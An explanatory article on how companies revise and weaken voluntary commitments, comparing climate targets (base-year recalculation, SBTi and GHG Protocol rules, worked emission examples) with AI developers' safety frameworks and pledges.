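# How companies revise and weaken voluntary commitments: climate targets and AI safety pledges

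## What do companies promise, and when does a revision count as weakening?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law required the company to make. In a climate target, a company promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by some future year. More than 11,000 companies have set targets through the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks them, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. The developers of the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for catastrophic risk and what they will do about the results. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve such developers.

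A company can revise a commitment it made voluntarily. Sometimes it should, because it has found an error in its figures or learned that a test did not measure what it was meant to, but sometimes the revision just makes the commitment easier to keep. To tell the difference, readers first need to know the parts of a commitment, because a company can change one part without changing the headline promise.

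### The parts of a climate target

A hypothetical manufacturer promises to cut its Scope 1 and 2 greenhouse gas emissions 40% from 2020 levels by 2030. It measures them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights methane and other gases by how strongly each warms the planet.

The boundary is the set of operations and emissions that the target covers. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* defines Scope 1 as direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 as emissions from generating the energy it buys, and Scope 3 as all other emissions in its value chain. For a carmaker, burning gas in the paint shop falls in Scope 1, generating the factory's electricity at a power station in Scope 2, and the petrol that drivers burn over the life of the car in Scope 3. The 40% promise covers Scopes 1 and 2 but leaves out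 Scope 3, which can be the largest of the three. A boundary can also leave out particular gases, countries or lines of business. The 2004 guidance co-produced by WBCSD, a business association for sustainable development, lets a company set a target for only some of the sources in its emissions inventory.

The base year is 2020, the target year is 2030 and the cut is 40%. If the manufacturer emitted 1,000,000 tonnes in 2020, it may emit no more than 600,000 in 2030. If it buys or sells a large factory in between, the accounting rules require it to recompute the 2020 figure so that both years cover the same operations. The pledge sets no limit for the years before 2030. A stricter pledge would cap total emissions over several years, for example at 3,000,000 tonnes from 2026 to 2030. The manufacturer's pledge also doesn't specify whether it may count offsets, which are reductions it pays for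 somewhere outside the boundary.

This target is absolute, meaning it limits total emissions. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output or revenue. Suppose the manufacturer made 100,000 machines in 2020, emitting 10 tonnes for each, and promised to cut that to 6 tonnes. If it then doubles production, it can keep the promise while emitting 1,200,000 tonnes, a fifth more than it started with. A company can meet an absolute target, on the other hand, by making less, without lowering its emissions per unit.

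### The parts of an AI safety commitment

One sentence in Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) can be divided into similar parts. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy ("we do not deploy") any model that crosses a capability threshold called "High" unless the company has first "sufficiently minimized" the model's dangers. Most of the detail below comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

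- The models covered are the boundary. Small changes of wording matter here, as they did when the White House collected safety pledges from AI companies in 2023. The July text covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier, and the September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recount. For a company behind the frontier, the second wording takes in models that the first left out.
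- The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers a response. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That date works rather like a base year. Against the tools of 2025, the same model would probably seem to add less.
- The test is whatever the developer does to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI tries to draw out the most a model can do, because a half-hearted test would leave a dangerous model below the line on paper.
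- The required safeguard is protection that "sufficiently" minimises the risk before release, along with security controls during development.
- The consequence is that OpenAI holds the model back. At a higher threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards while it is still building the model.
- The strength of the verb decides how firmly all of this binds. Zhu ranks commitments on a ladder from "must" down to "may" and puts plain statements of practice, such as "we do not deploy", on the top rung. Amazon wrote that its development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

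Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's emissions figures can calculate whether it kept its promise. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" has no unit of measurement. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A developer could therefore apply a lower standard without changing the text, and an outsider comparing two versions would not see the change.

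### Who sets the rules and who watches

Three organisations do most of the work of setting rules for corporate climate targets, checking the targets and collecting companies' disclosures. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and WBCSD launched in 1998, writes the accounting rules, which define what counts as an emission, which company it belongs to and when a company must recalculate an old figure. Its main corporate rulebook dates from 2004, and GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard* development plan (2026) describes a third version in preparation. SBTi judges the targets, and its subsidiary SBTi Services checks each one a company submits. CDP runs a disclosure system through which over 22,000 companies reported environmental information in 2025, up from fewer than 5,000 in 2014. None of the three is a regulator, although disclosure laws increasingly use the Protocol's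 rules.

The force of a company's target can change without any change to its wording, because the rule-setters revise their rules too. SBTi released a new version of its main standard in June 2026, and from February 2028 every new target must follow it. Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, explains that companies must set separate targets for Scope 1 and Scope 2, so the invented manufacturer's target would then fail. In other respects the new version is looser. Companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", meaning that they should use every available means and address any obstacles. Watson adds that companies with existing targets can adopt this approach at once. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* points out that long-term net-zero targets become optional, and warns that so many options may make targets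 harder to compare.

AI has no equivalent of the GHG Protocol. The closest thing to a common template is the set of commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They expected to revise their approaches and, according to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promised to be open about such changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement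 but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

Each developer still picks its own thresholds and tests. Developers are monitored by METR, academic researchers and The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks both changes to safety policies and violations of them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for writing the standards by which others judge them. California and the European Union now also place duties on developers that revise a framework. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it but lets them choose the thresholds, so much of the content remains voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to address the legal requirements and kept a separate Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

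### Missing, correcting, weakening and going quiet

News coverage tends to run together four different things a company can do with a promise.

A company can fall short of a pledge without changing its wording. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their White House pledges, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the average score was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These figures probably overstate the failures, because a zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and for most of the pledges the companies had never promised to publish any. Vague wording also made the pledges difficult to score. The Seoul deadline was easier to check. Six of the sixteen original signatories do not appear on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, which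 came ten months after the French summit.

A revision can correct a promise without weakening it. A company that finds a faulty meter and recalculates its base-year emissions changes the published figure, and perhaps the tonnes it can emit under its target, but it has still promised to cut its actual base-year emissions by the same percentage. The GHG Protocol requires such recalculations whether they raise or lower the base-year figure.

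Weakening means a material change that leaves the company with less to do. Zhu treats a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what consequences follow. If a developer promises to test for a list of dangers "including" cyberattacks and later drops cyberattacks from the list, Zhu counts the change as material, but not if the list began with "for example", since the general rule still covers the missing item. Moving a promise out of the framework into a non-binding list of recommendations also counts as material. Zhu records revisions that tighten one thing and loosen another as weakenings, a strict choice that another researcher might not make.

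A company can also stop mentioning a target in its annual reports without announcing that the target has lapsed. It may have met the target, merged it into another goal or abandoned it, and the omission alone doesn't show which.

A company that expects to miss a target can hide the miss by weakening the target first and then reporting success. If the manufacturer is heading for a 28% cut and lowers its promise to 25%, it will beat the new target. A good record of kept promises is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how their wording has changed.

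### A test for telling correction from weakening

Four questions help to sort a revision:

1. Does the new version require less of the same operations, or of the same models?
2. Did the company announce the change, clearly enough for a reader to know which promise moved and in which direction?
3. Could an outsider check the reason it gave?
4. Did the change come before the promise began to bind, or after?

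Only the first bears on whether a revision is a weakening, because a company can announce a weakening and argue for it well. The other three bear on how far to believe a company that calls its revision a correction. Timing matters because a company has to do little to keep a promise until the deadline is close or a model has crossed the threshold. A company that finds a flaw in its own rule at exactly that point has an obvious interest in finding one.

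The manufacturer's revision is clearly a weakening. In 2028 it still emits 800,000 tonnes, and it moves its target year from 2030 to 2035, explaining in its annual report that it wants to "align with long-term strategy". The change allows the same factories to emit more. If emissions fall in a straight line to 600,000 tonnes and then stay there, the delay adds 500,000 tonnes by 2035, half of what the company emitted in 2020. The company did announce the change, which counts in its favour, but nobody can check the reason it gave, and it made the revision two years before the deadline, when it was well behind.

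An AI case can be much harder to judge. In a hypothetical example, a developer has promised to hold back any model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon until it has safeguards in place. It tests for this ability with a written exam that has a threshold of 80%, and a new model scores 85%. Biologists tell the developer that the exam rewards textbook knowledge anyone can look up. Before releasing the model, the developer publishes a revised framework that replaces the exam with a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. The model helps them a little, but not enough to cross the new threshold, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards.

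The developer now does less for the same model than the old test required, but it may be serving the promise's purpose as well as before, since the exam may never have measured real danger. It announced the change clearly, but outsiders can only partly check its reason. Other biologists can assess the complaint about the exam, but the developer withholds the details of the trial as hazardous, and the Seoul text allows signatories to withhold information that would increase risk. The timing could hardly have been worse. Outsiders can't tell whether this is a correction or a weakening. An independent evaluator with access to the trial might settle the question. It would also have helped if the developer had called the exam provisional before the model sat it, or had kept the old safeguards on until others had examined the new test.

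### When a retreat is an improvement

John Lang, who leads a project that monitors net-zero pledges, argues in Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) that some apparent retreats make a company's climate position more honest. He says large companies are mostly withdrawing unsubstantiated claims of carbon neutrality, under pressure from lawsuits and new rules on misleading green claims, and he sees this as good news.

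Withdrawing a claim of carbon neutrality does not always weaken a company's commitment. A company that emits 500,000 tonnes and buys offsets for 500,000 may call itself carbon neutral. If many of those offsets came from forests that nobody was going to cut down, the claim was false, and withdrawing it puts no extra carbon in the air. WBCSD noted in its 2004 guidance that there was no generally accepted way to quantify offsets, and it told companies to report their own emissions separately. If the company replaces the claim with a target for cutting its own emissions, it has taken on more work with the same operations. If it stops buying offsets and puts nothing in their place, the effect depends on how many of the offsets were real.

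Lang's evidence does not support the broader conclusion that companies are refining their goals. The article cites a 23% rise in corporate target-setting over 18 months and a steady increase in emissions disclosure, but both could happen while companies with older targets were loosening them. A claim to be carbon neutral today is also not a promise about future conduct, so withdrawing one is little evidence of how companies treat their promises. The retreats that Lang lists at the start, such as BP abandoning its target to cut oil and gas output by 2030 and Volvo and Air New Zealand weakening near-term ambitions, are changes to what the companies had said they would do rather than withdrawn offset claims.

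## How do acquisitions, sales and boundary changes alter a climate target?

When a company sells a factory, its reported emissions fall and the buyer's rise, even though the factory burns the same fuel as before. Recalculating base-year emissions, also called rebasing, keeps these deals from looking like progress or failure.

Companies have a lot of discretion over when and how they recalculate their base-year emissions. A company that doesn't recalculate after selling a large part of its business can end up with a much easier target, even though the target's wording hasn't changed.

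### What triggers a recalculation

The GHG Protocol's 2004 Corporate Standard still sets the triggers, and slides for the expert working group that is revising it, GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #5* (2026), quote the current text. A company must recalculate if any of these has a significant effect on its base-year emissions:

- a structural change, meaning a merger, an acquisition, a divestment, or the transfer of an activity to or from an outside contractor
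- a change in calculation methods, or an improvement in the data
- the discovery of a significant error, or of several small errors that add up to one

Organic growth and decline don't trigger a recalculation of the base year. If a company adds a night shift and emits more, or loses customers and emits less, its base year stays the same because its emissions really did change. Plant closures are also treated as organic. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #9* (2025), the organisation's staff told a working group member that a company must not recalculate when it shuts a facility and either stops production or moves it to another site, because the facility has not passed to another owner.

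After an acquisition or sale, a company works out how much the deal would change its base-year emissions and compares the result with its significance threshold. If the change is big enough, the company adds the base-year emissions of the business it bought, or subtracts those of the business it sold. It then applies the promised percentage cut to the new total.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm emitted 100 kilotonnes (kt, thousands of tonnes) in 2020 and promised to cut its emissions by 40%, to 60 kt, by 2030. In 2025 it emitted 85 kt, a 15% cut.

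Suppose a firm emitted 100 kt in 2020, its base year, and pledged to cut that by 40%. In 2025 it emits 85 kt and buys a business whose emissions fell from 50 kt to 45 kt over the same period. Together they emit 130 kt, which is 30% above the firm's original base year, although both businesses have cut their emissions. If the firm adds the acquired business's 50 kt to its base year, the base rises to 150 kt and the target limit rises from 60 kt to 90 kt. Combined emissions are then 13% below the base.

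Suppose instead that the company sells a unit that emitted 30 kt in 2020 and 28 kt in 2025, leaving operations that emit 57 kt. That is 43% below the original 2020 baseline of 100 kt, so the company can announce that it has met its target five years early. But the remaining operations have cut their emissions by only 19%, from 70 kt to 57 kt, and under the recalculated target they still have to reach 42 kt.

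| | 2020 base (kt) | 2025 emissions (kt) | Change | 2030 limit (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 | 85 | −15% | 60 |
| Purchase, old base | 100 | 130 | +30% | 60 |
| Purchase, recalculated | 150 | 130 | −13% | 90 |
| Sale, old base | 100 | 57 | −43% | 60 |
| Sale, recalculated | 70 | 57 | −19% | 42 |

If a company keeps its old base year, an acquisition makes its target harder to meet and a sale makes it easier. After the purchase, the firm would have to cut emissions by 54% in five years, from 130 kt to 60 kt. After the sale, it would already have met its target. Companies therefore have good reason to recalculate the base year after acquisitions but not after sales, so outsiders should check that they treat both alike. Failing to recalculate after a sale this large effectively weakens the target, because the firm's remaining operations no longer have to cut emissions.

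The timing of a deal can also distort the result. If the firm closes its purchase on 1 October 2025, it may count only the last three months of the new business's emissions that year, about 11 kt. If it then adds the full 50 kt to the base year, it will report a cut of 36%, mostly because the two figures cover different lengths of time. It needs to count either the whole year or the same part of the year in both 2025 and the base year. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026) record broad support for recommending the whole year, though most members also wanted to let companies recalculate only for the part of the year after the deal.

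A company can follow every recalculation rule and still improve its reported progress by buying and selling businesses. The firm's progress rises from 15% to 19% when it sells the unit, because that unit had cut its emissions by only 7%. It could then buy a business that emitted 30 kt in 2020 and 15 kt in 2025. Its base-year emissions would go back up to 100 kt, its current emissions would be 72 kt, and it would report a 28% cut, although more than half of that cut was made under the acquired business's previous owner.

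A company can also lose credit this way. If the unit it sold had cut its emissions from 30 kt to 18 kt, the operations it kept would show a cut of only 4%. A member of the working group raised this objection at the August 2026 meeting. GHG Protocol's staff replied that recalculation exists to separate real changes in emissions from changes in what the company counts, and that a company may be better off reporting investments in such cuts outside its emissions inventory. The staff's answer seems right, because the buyer's recalculated accounts will include the same cuts and both companies would otherwise claim them.

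### What counts as significant

The 2004 standard doesn't specify how large a change must be to trigger a recalculation. It requires a company to have a recalculation policy, which must state a significance threshold "if applicable". *Design Principles*, older guidance for companies in a US Environmental Protection Agency programme, told each company to use its "best judgement" in defining significance.

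Many companies use a threshold of 5% of base-year emissions, which can be a large share of the cut they have promised. A 5% change in the base year equals an eighth of a promised 40% cut and half of a promised 10% cut. A member of the working group similarly argued in May 2025 that companies should consider the threshold alongside the size of the cuts they have pledged.

The effect of a 5% threshold also depends on which emissions total the company measures it against. For example, suppose a company emits 20 kt in Scope 1, 10 kt in Scope 2 and 970 kt in Scope 3, and its target covers Scopes 1 and 2. If it sells a plant that emits 4 kt of Scope 1, it removes 0.4% of its whole inventory, 20% of its Scope 1 emissions and 13% of the emissions under the target. If the company applies the threshold to its whole inventory, it can leave its base-year emissions unchanged and report the sale as a 13%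 cut, a third of the way to a 40% target.

SBTi's current *Mandatory Five-Year Review Form* requires a company to recalculate its base year if total base-year emissions change by 5%, and its target if emissions within the target's boundary change by 5% or more. But when a target covers several scopes, a 5% change in one of them may not trigger a recalculation. In an example from WBCSD, a company has a single target for all three scopes, and new calculation methods change its Scope 3 emissions by 5%. This changes the total emissions covered by the target by only 4%, so the company doesn't need to recalculate.

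Under SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), the same company would have to, because the new test is a cumulative change of 5% or more in any one scope.

### Small sales and offsetting deals

The word "cumulative" matters because a company can sell its factories one at a time. If the firm in the worked example sells three units that each emitted 4 kt in both 2020 and 2025, no single sale reaches 5% of its base-year emissions, but together the sales remove 12 kt from its current emissions. The firm then reports a 27% cut if it doesn't recalculate its base year, and a 17% cut if it does.

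In the 2004 text quoted in GHG Protocol's slides, the explicit wording about adding up small changes applies to errors. When a member asked in August 2026 about several small changes spread over several years, the staff said the existing provisions were meant to cover them but the new draft might need to be clearer. Until the wording is clearer, a company could plausibly read the rule as counting small sales together or separately, and an outsider who sees only the individual sales can't tell whether the company split them up deliberately.

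Another member asked whether a company may net a purchase against a sale. The subgroup drafting the rules had not specifically considered this. The staff suggested a possible rule that any single event above the threshold triggers a recalculation, while the member favoured netting unless the deals change the nature of the business. If the purchase and the sale involve equal base-year emissions in the same scopes, the base year is the same with or without netting. But netting would make disclosure worse, because a company that swaps a slow-improving plant for one that somebody else has already cleaned up would have no recalculation to report, and a reader would see only a sudden improvement.

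### When nobody measured the base year

Suppose the business that the firm bought never measured its emissions in 2020. Members of the working group noted that this is common, because companies often buy small firms with no data for past years. The firm then has four options:

1. It can reconstruct the emissions from old records of fuel, electricity or production.
2. It can measure the business now and scale backwards, using something like revenue or output.
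3. It can move its base year to a more recent one.
4. It can disclose that it has not recalculated.

Old fuel records are the best option, since the firm can calculate emissions from them directly. Scaling back from the business's 2025 emissions of 45 kt is much less certain. If its output was the same in 2020, scaling by output gives a 2020 figure of 45 kt, which leaves out the 5 kt the business actually cut and gives the firm a limit of 87 kt instead of 90 kt. If its revenue was 20% higher in 2020 because prices have since fallen, scaling by revenue gives 54 kt and a limit of about 92 kt. The firm would report 10% progress if it scaled by output and 16% if it scaled by revenue. Both methods are defensible, so unless the firm publishes the alternatives, outsiders can't tell whether it chose a method for its result.

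Resetting the base year avoids the guesswork, but the target then ignores any earlier change in emissions. This matters most when emissions have risen, because the reset loosens the target. If a company's emissions have grown from 100 kt to 120 kt since 2020 and it resets its base year to 2025 while still promising a 40% cut, its limit rises from 60 kt to 72 kt. For a company whose emissions have fallen, the same reset makes the target stricter. In August 2026, 23 of 34 working-group members wanted to require companies to disclose any base-year reset since their last report and explain the reason. The other 11 wanted to recommend it.

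The last option, letting companies disclose that they have not recalculated after a structural change, has met the most opposition. In September 2025, five of the ten subgroup members who voted disagreed with it and three agreed. By August 2026 the staff were presenting it as the last resort in a ranked list, and 22 of 33 members of the full group supported it outright. One member still warned that it could undermine consistency and needed careful limits. The option seems reasonable for an honest company that has made a minor acquisition and lacks records, but it would be hard to justify for a company that has sold a large unit, since the seller had years to measure that unit's emissions.

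### Choosing which emissions to count

A company that owns part of a business has to decide how much of that business's emissions to count as its own. Under the equity share approach, it counts emissions in proportion to its ownership. Under a control approach, it counts all emissions from the operations it controls and none from the rest.

Suppose a company owns 40% of a smelter that emits 50 kt, and another company runs it. The first company counts 20 kt under equity share and none under operational control. If it switched from equity share to operational control and kept its old base year, its emissions would appear to fall by 20 kt. SBTi's new standard requires a company to check whether to recalculate after such a switch.

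Recalculation would remove the false cut, but it would also remove the smelter from the target. The company would accurately report progress on a smaller set of operations, and no target would cover its share of the smelter unless the operator had one. The switch might still be legitimate, for instance if a new disclosure law required it. An outsider would want to know how much of the old boundary the new one excludes, and whether the excluded operations were the ones doing badly.

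SBTi's new standard also sets the boundary at the ultimate parent company and requires the target to cover all subsidiaries. A subsidiary that operates as a distinct business may set its own boundary, but it has to justify doing so and name its parent.

Outsourcing changes the boundary less visibly, since the company neither buys nor sells a business. Suppose the firm in the worked example has a delivery fleet that emitted 10 kt in 2020 and 9 kt in 2025. It sells the trucks and hires a haulier to make the same deliveries, which moves those emissions from its Scope 1 to its Scope 3. If the target covers only Scopes 1 and 2, the emissions it counts drop to 76 kt, a 24% cut against the old base year. Taking the fleet's 10 kt out of the base year reduces the cut to 16%. As with the smelter, the corrected figure is accurate, but the target no longer covers the delivery emissions.

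The 2004 standard already lists outsourcing as a trigger for recalculating base-year emissions. For the new version, 19 of 36 members wanted to require companies to apply such shifts between scopes to the base year, and 11 wanted only to recommend it. One member pointed out that a recommendation would be hard to reconcile with the existing requirement to recalculate for structural changes. Recalculating can be difficult because a company that has outsourced its trucking may know how much fuel it burned in total in 2020 but not how much its trucks used, and Scope 3 data are generally worse than Scope 1 data. Members also asked whether the company should move the old figure to Scope 3 unchanged or recompute it as if the haulier had been driving all along. The minutes record no answer, only an invitation to suggest guidance.

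### SBTi's rules now and from 2027

In December 2026, companies with SBTi targets still follow the older rules. SBTi's *Forging the Next Chapter* describes the main safeguard, a review of each target at least every five years, which the company has 12 months to complete. If a change of 5% or more means that a target no longer meets SBTi's criteria, the company must submit a new one under the latest applicable criteria. A recalculation can therefore make the target tougher as well as change the number of tonnes.

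Version 2.0 of the Corporate Net-Zero Standard takes effect on 31 January 2027, a year before it becomes compulsory for new targets, according to SBTi's *Main Changes Document Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026). Companies whose five-year reviews fall due around then can ask for an extension, which SBTi's *What companies need to know about updates to the Mandatory Five-Year Review* presents as a way to update their targets once, under the new standard. A company can request an extension for its Scope 3 targets alone, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated mandatory five-year review*. The extension is sensible administration, but it means some targets will go longer than five years without a full review.

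Under the new standard, a company must check whether to recalculate its base year whenever it buys or sells a business, changes its approach to ownership, or moves emissions between scopes. For better data, new methods and calculation errors, it checks at the end of the five-year target cycle. This spares companies constant rework, but a company that finds a serious error in the second year of the cycle could keep reporting progress against a faulty base year until the fifth.

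When the changes pass the threshold, the company must send the new figures to SBTi for review, and an approved validation body decides whether the target still meets the standard. Companies in Category A, which face the more demanding of SBTi's two sets of requirements, must also have an independent third party check the new figures. Every company must publish the recalculation and the reasons for it in its next reporting cycle. These requirements remove much of the discretion the 2004 standard allows, but only for companies that choose to have SBTi validate their targets.

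Version 2.0 also requires each company to adopt a new base year at the start of every cycle, normally the most recent year with full data. This should make acquisitions easier to handle, because the company will rarely need to estimate what an acquired business emitted a decade ago. SBTi calls the change "a continuation, not a reset", but that depends on whether a company that missed its last target has to make up the shortfall in the next one. Suppose a company promised to cut emissions from 100 kt to 80 kt but only reached 95 kt. If it then promises another 20% cut from its new base year, its limit is 76 kt, whereas a company that had met the first target would be aiming for 64 kt. SBTi expects companies to show continued progress across cycles, and its methods may require a steeper cut from the company that fell short. Readers will still need the older figures to see the shortfall. Companies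 may describe their targets relative to an earlier year if the validator has confirmed that the ambition is equivalent, but the standard doesn't require them to.

### Will the GHG Protocol make a threshold compulsory?

The revised GHG Protocol Corporate Standard will probably require every company to set a significance threshold, although companies may remain free to choose a number above 5%. The working group's votes are indicative polls, and the GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board has to approve the final text, but the votes have been fairly consistent. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #7* (2025) records that 11 of 13 voters wanted to make every company set a threshold. Nine of 11 thought 5% was the right level if the standard named one, and nobody voted for 10%. In the full working group, 43 of 47 members later supported a compulsory threshold.

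Members have disagreed about how binding the 5% figure should be. December 2025 slides from GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #11* (2025) list this as an open question. In later polling, 13 of 18 subgroup members backed a recommended number. In August 2026, the full group voted on 5% of total Scope 1, Scope 2 or Scope 3 emissions as a "recommended maximum", with 24 of 35 members in favour, six against and five abstaining.

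Supporters of a single numerical threshold argue that different thresholds make companies hard to compare. They also think a set number would help employees persuade colleagues that a recalculation is necessary. Some opponents worry about the cost, because an auditor may have to check every recalculated figure, and worry that companies with long acquisition plans would have to recalculate repeatedly. One member cited guidance under IFRS, the international reporting standards, that structural changes should not lead companies to restate past emissions.

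A better objection is that a small error can determine whether a company has met its target. A firm that has cut its emissions from 100 kt to 59.5 kt has beaten a 40% target. If it then discovers that it emitted 98 kt in the base year, the cut was 39.3% and it missed the target. The error is only 2%, so under a 5% threshold the firm would not have to correct it. The member who raised this opposed putting any prescriptive number in the standard, but the objection seems to be a reason to add a second test to the 5% rule, requiring a company to recalculate whenever a change would affect whether it has met its target. The staff acknowledged that the draft may need criteria of this kind.

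A recommendation would be weaker than SBTi's rule, though perhaps not by much. One member said in May 2025 that auditors often treat recommendations as requirements. A company that chose 10% would at least have to state that figure, and readers could ask why it chose it.

None of this is in force. In December 2025, GHG Protocol's *Phase 1 Progress Update* (2025) scheduled a full draft for public consultation in mid-2026. GHG Protocol now plans to publish the draft in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard in the last quarter of 2028, mainly because it is now writing the standard jointly with ISO, the international standards body. For at least two more years, a company without an SBTi target can set its own threshold under the 2004 text.

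### When the accounts are right and the emissions continue

A company can follow all these rules without reducing total emissions. In the worked example, selling the unit does not itself change the unit's 28 kt of emissions. Recalculation stops the firm from claiming those 28 kt as a cut, but it doesn't limit what the unit emits after the sale.

Before the sale, the firm had promised to cut emissions from all its operations to 60 kt a year by 2030. A correct recalculation subtracts the sold unit's 18 kt share of that limit, leaving a target of 42 kt for the remaining operations. If the new owner has no target and runs the unit as before, the unit and the seller's remaining operations will together emit 70 kt in 2030, even if the seller keeps its promise. The sale has therefore removed 10 kt a year of promised cuts, although no one has broken a rule or misreported a figure.

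If the buyer has an equivalent target with the same base year, the duty to cut the unit's emissions passes to the buyer, which adds the unit's 30 kt to its own base year and must cut that to 18 kt. An outsider therefore needs to know who bought the unit as well as how the seller did its calculations. A buyer without a target may invest in the unit and run it more cleanly than the seller did, or it may expand production. The seller's accounts won't show which of these happened.

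If the firm had closed the unit instead of selling it, it would still emit 57 kt, but it could properly report a 43% cut, because a closure counts as organic decline and leaves base-year emissions at 100 kt. Some of the climate benefit would be lost if customers switched to a competitor that pollutes as much. Even so, the rules allow a company to count the reduction from closing a dirty plant but not from selling it. A company that sells the plant without recalculating its base year claims that reduction anyway, and also receives the sale price.

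A seller that wants the promise to still apply after the sale could require the buyer to accept the unit's 18 kt limit in the sale contract. It could also keep publishing the unit's emissions, if the buyer agrees to supply the figures. The recalculation rules require neither, because they are meant to keep one company's figures comparable over time.

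## How can a climate target be loosened while looking the same or stronger?

Even without buying or selling assets, a company can loosen its climate target by changing the target's terms. The new target may look more ambitious than the old one because people tend to remember the percentage, and few work out how fast the company now has to cut emissions.

### A larger cut over a longer period

Dividing the promised cut by the number of years available gives the effort that a target requires each year:

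Annual effort = percentage cut ÷ (target year − base year)

Suppose a company promises to cut its emissions 20% between 2015 and 2020, which requires an average cut of 4 percentage points a year. It then changes the promise to a 30% cut between 2015 and 2030. The headline number is larger, but the company now has fifteen years to reach it, so the required average drops to 2 points a year.

This helps most if the company has fallen behind. For example, a company might have emitted 100 kt in 2015 and 94 kt in 2018. A straight line to the old target would put its emissions at 88 kt in 2018, so it would have to cut 7 kt in each of the next two years to catch up. A straight line to the new target would put them at 94 kt, so the company is back on schedule without having cut anything more.

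The longer target could still be better for the climate eventually. If the company had met the old target and then stayed at 80 kt, it would have emitted 1,240 kt from 2016 to 2030, compared with 1,260 kt on a straight line to the new target. The totals would be equal in 2032, and after that the total under the new target would be lower. But this assumes that the company would have stopped cutting emissions in 2020, although investors would probably have expected another target then. It also assumes steady cuts until 2030, and a company with fifteen years to meet a target can leave most of the cuts until the end.

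*The Problem(s) with Corporate Climate Commitments* (Callery, 2021) found that, across both new and revised targets, headline cuts were growing and deadlines were moving further out, while the cut required per year was shrinking. The median target required a cut of 2.1% a year, half the 4.2% that SBTi considered necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C.

### An earlier and dirtier base year

A company can also raise its headline percentage by measuring from a year when it emitted more. Suppose it emitted 120 kt in 2010 and 100 kt in 2015, and has promised a 30% cut from 2015, which limits it to 70 kt. Changing the target to a 40% cut from 2010 raises the limit to 72 kt. The percentage goes up by ten points, but the company may emit 2 kt more, because the new target counts the 20 kt it had already cut by 2015. It would have to promise a cut of about 42% from 2010 to keep the old limit.

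The formula for annual effort doesn't reveal this change of base year. If the old target is a 30% cut from 2015 levels by 2030 and the new one is a 40% cut from 2010 levels by 2030, both require 2 percentage points a year. Because the percentages apply to different starting emissions, a reader has to convert them into tonnes to compare the targets.

Shell's *Energy Transition Strategy 2024* (2024) shows that the choice of base year can greatly change how large a target looks. It set a new ambition to cut customers' emissions from Shell's oil products by 15–20% by 2030, compared with 2021. Shell notes that this is also a cut of more than 40% compared with 2016. Those emissions were 819 million tonnes in 2016, 569 million in 2021 and 517 million in 2023, so most of the 40% had already happened when Shell announced the ambition. About 8 percentage points of the 40% reflect a change in how Shell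 classified some contracts, which affected the volumes it reported. Shell published both percentages and led with the smaller one, so this isn't an example of backdating, but giving only the larger one would have made the ambition look much stronger.

### Ranges, intensity, coverage and offsets

A company can loosen a target by replacing a single number with a range, because it can then keep its promise by reaching the easier end. Changing 75% to "65–75%" keeps the old figure visible but lowers the minimum by ten percentage points. A range can be a sensible way to express uncertainty, but a company that was only less sure of the outcome could have put 75% in the middle instead of at the top.

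Switching from an absolute target to an intensity target is harder to judge, because the effect depends on how much output grows. If a company that emits 100 kt replaces a 30% absolute cut with a 40% cut in emissions per unit of output, the new target is stricter as long as output grows by less than about 17%. If output grows by 25%, the new target allows 75 kt, compared with 70 kt under the old one. An outsider who doesn't know the company's growth plans can't tell whether it expected the new target to be stricter or looser.

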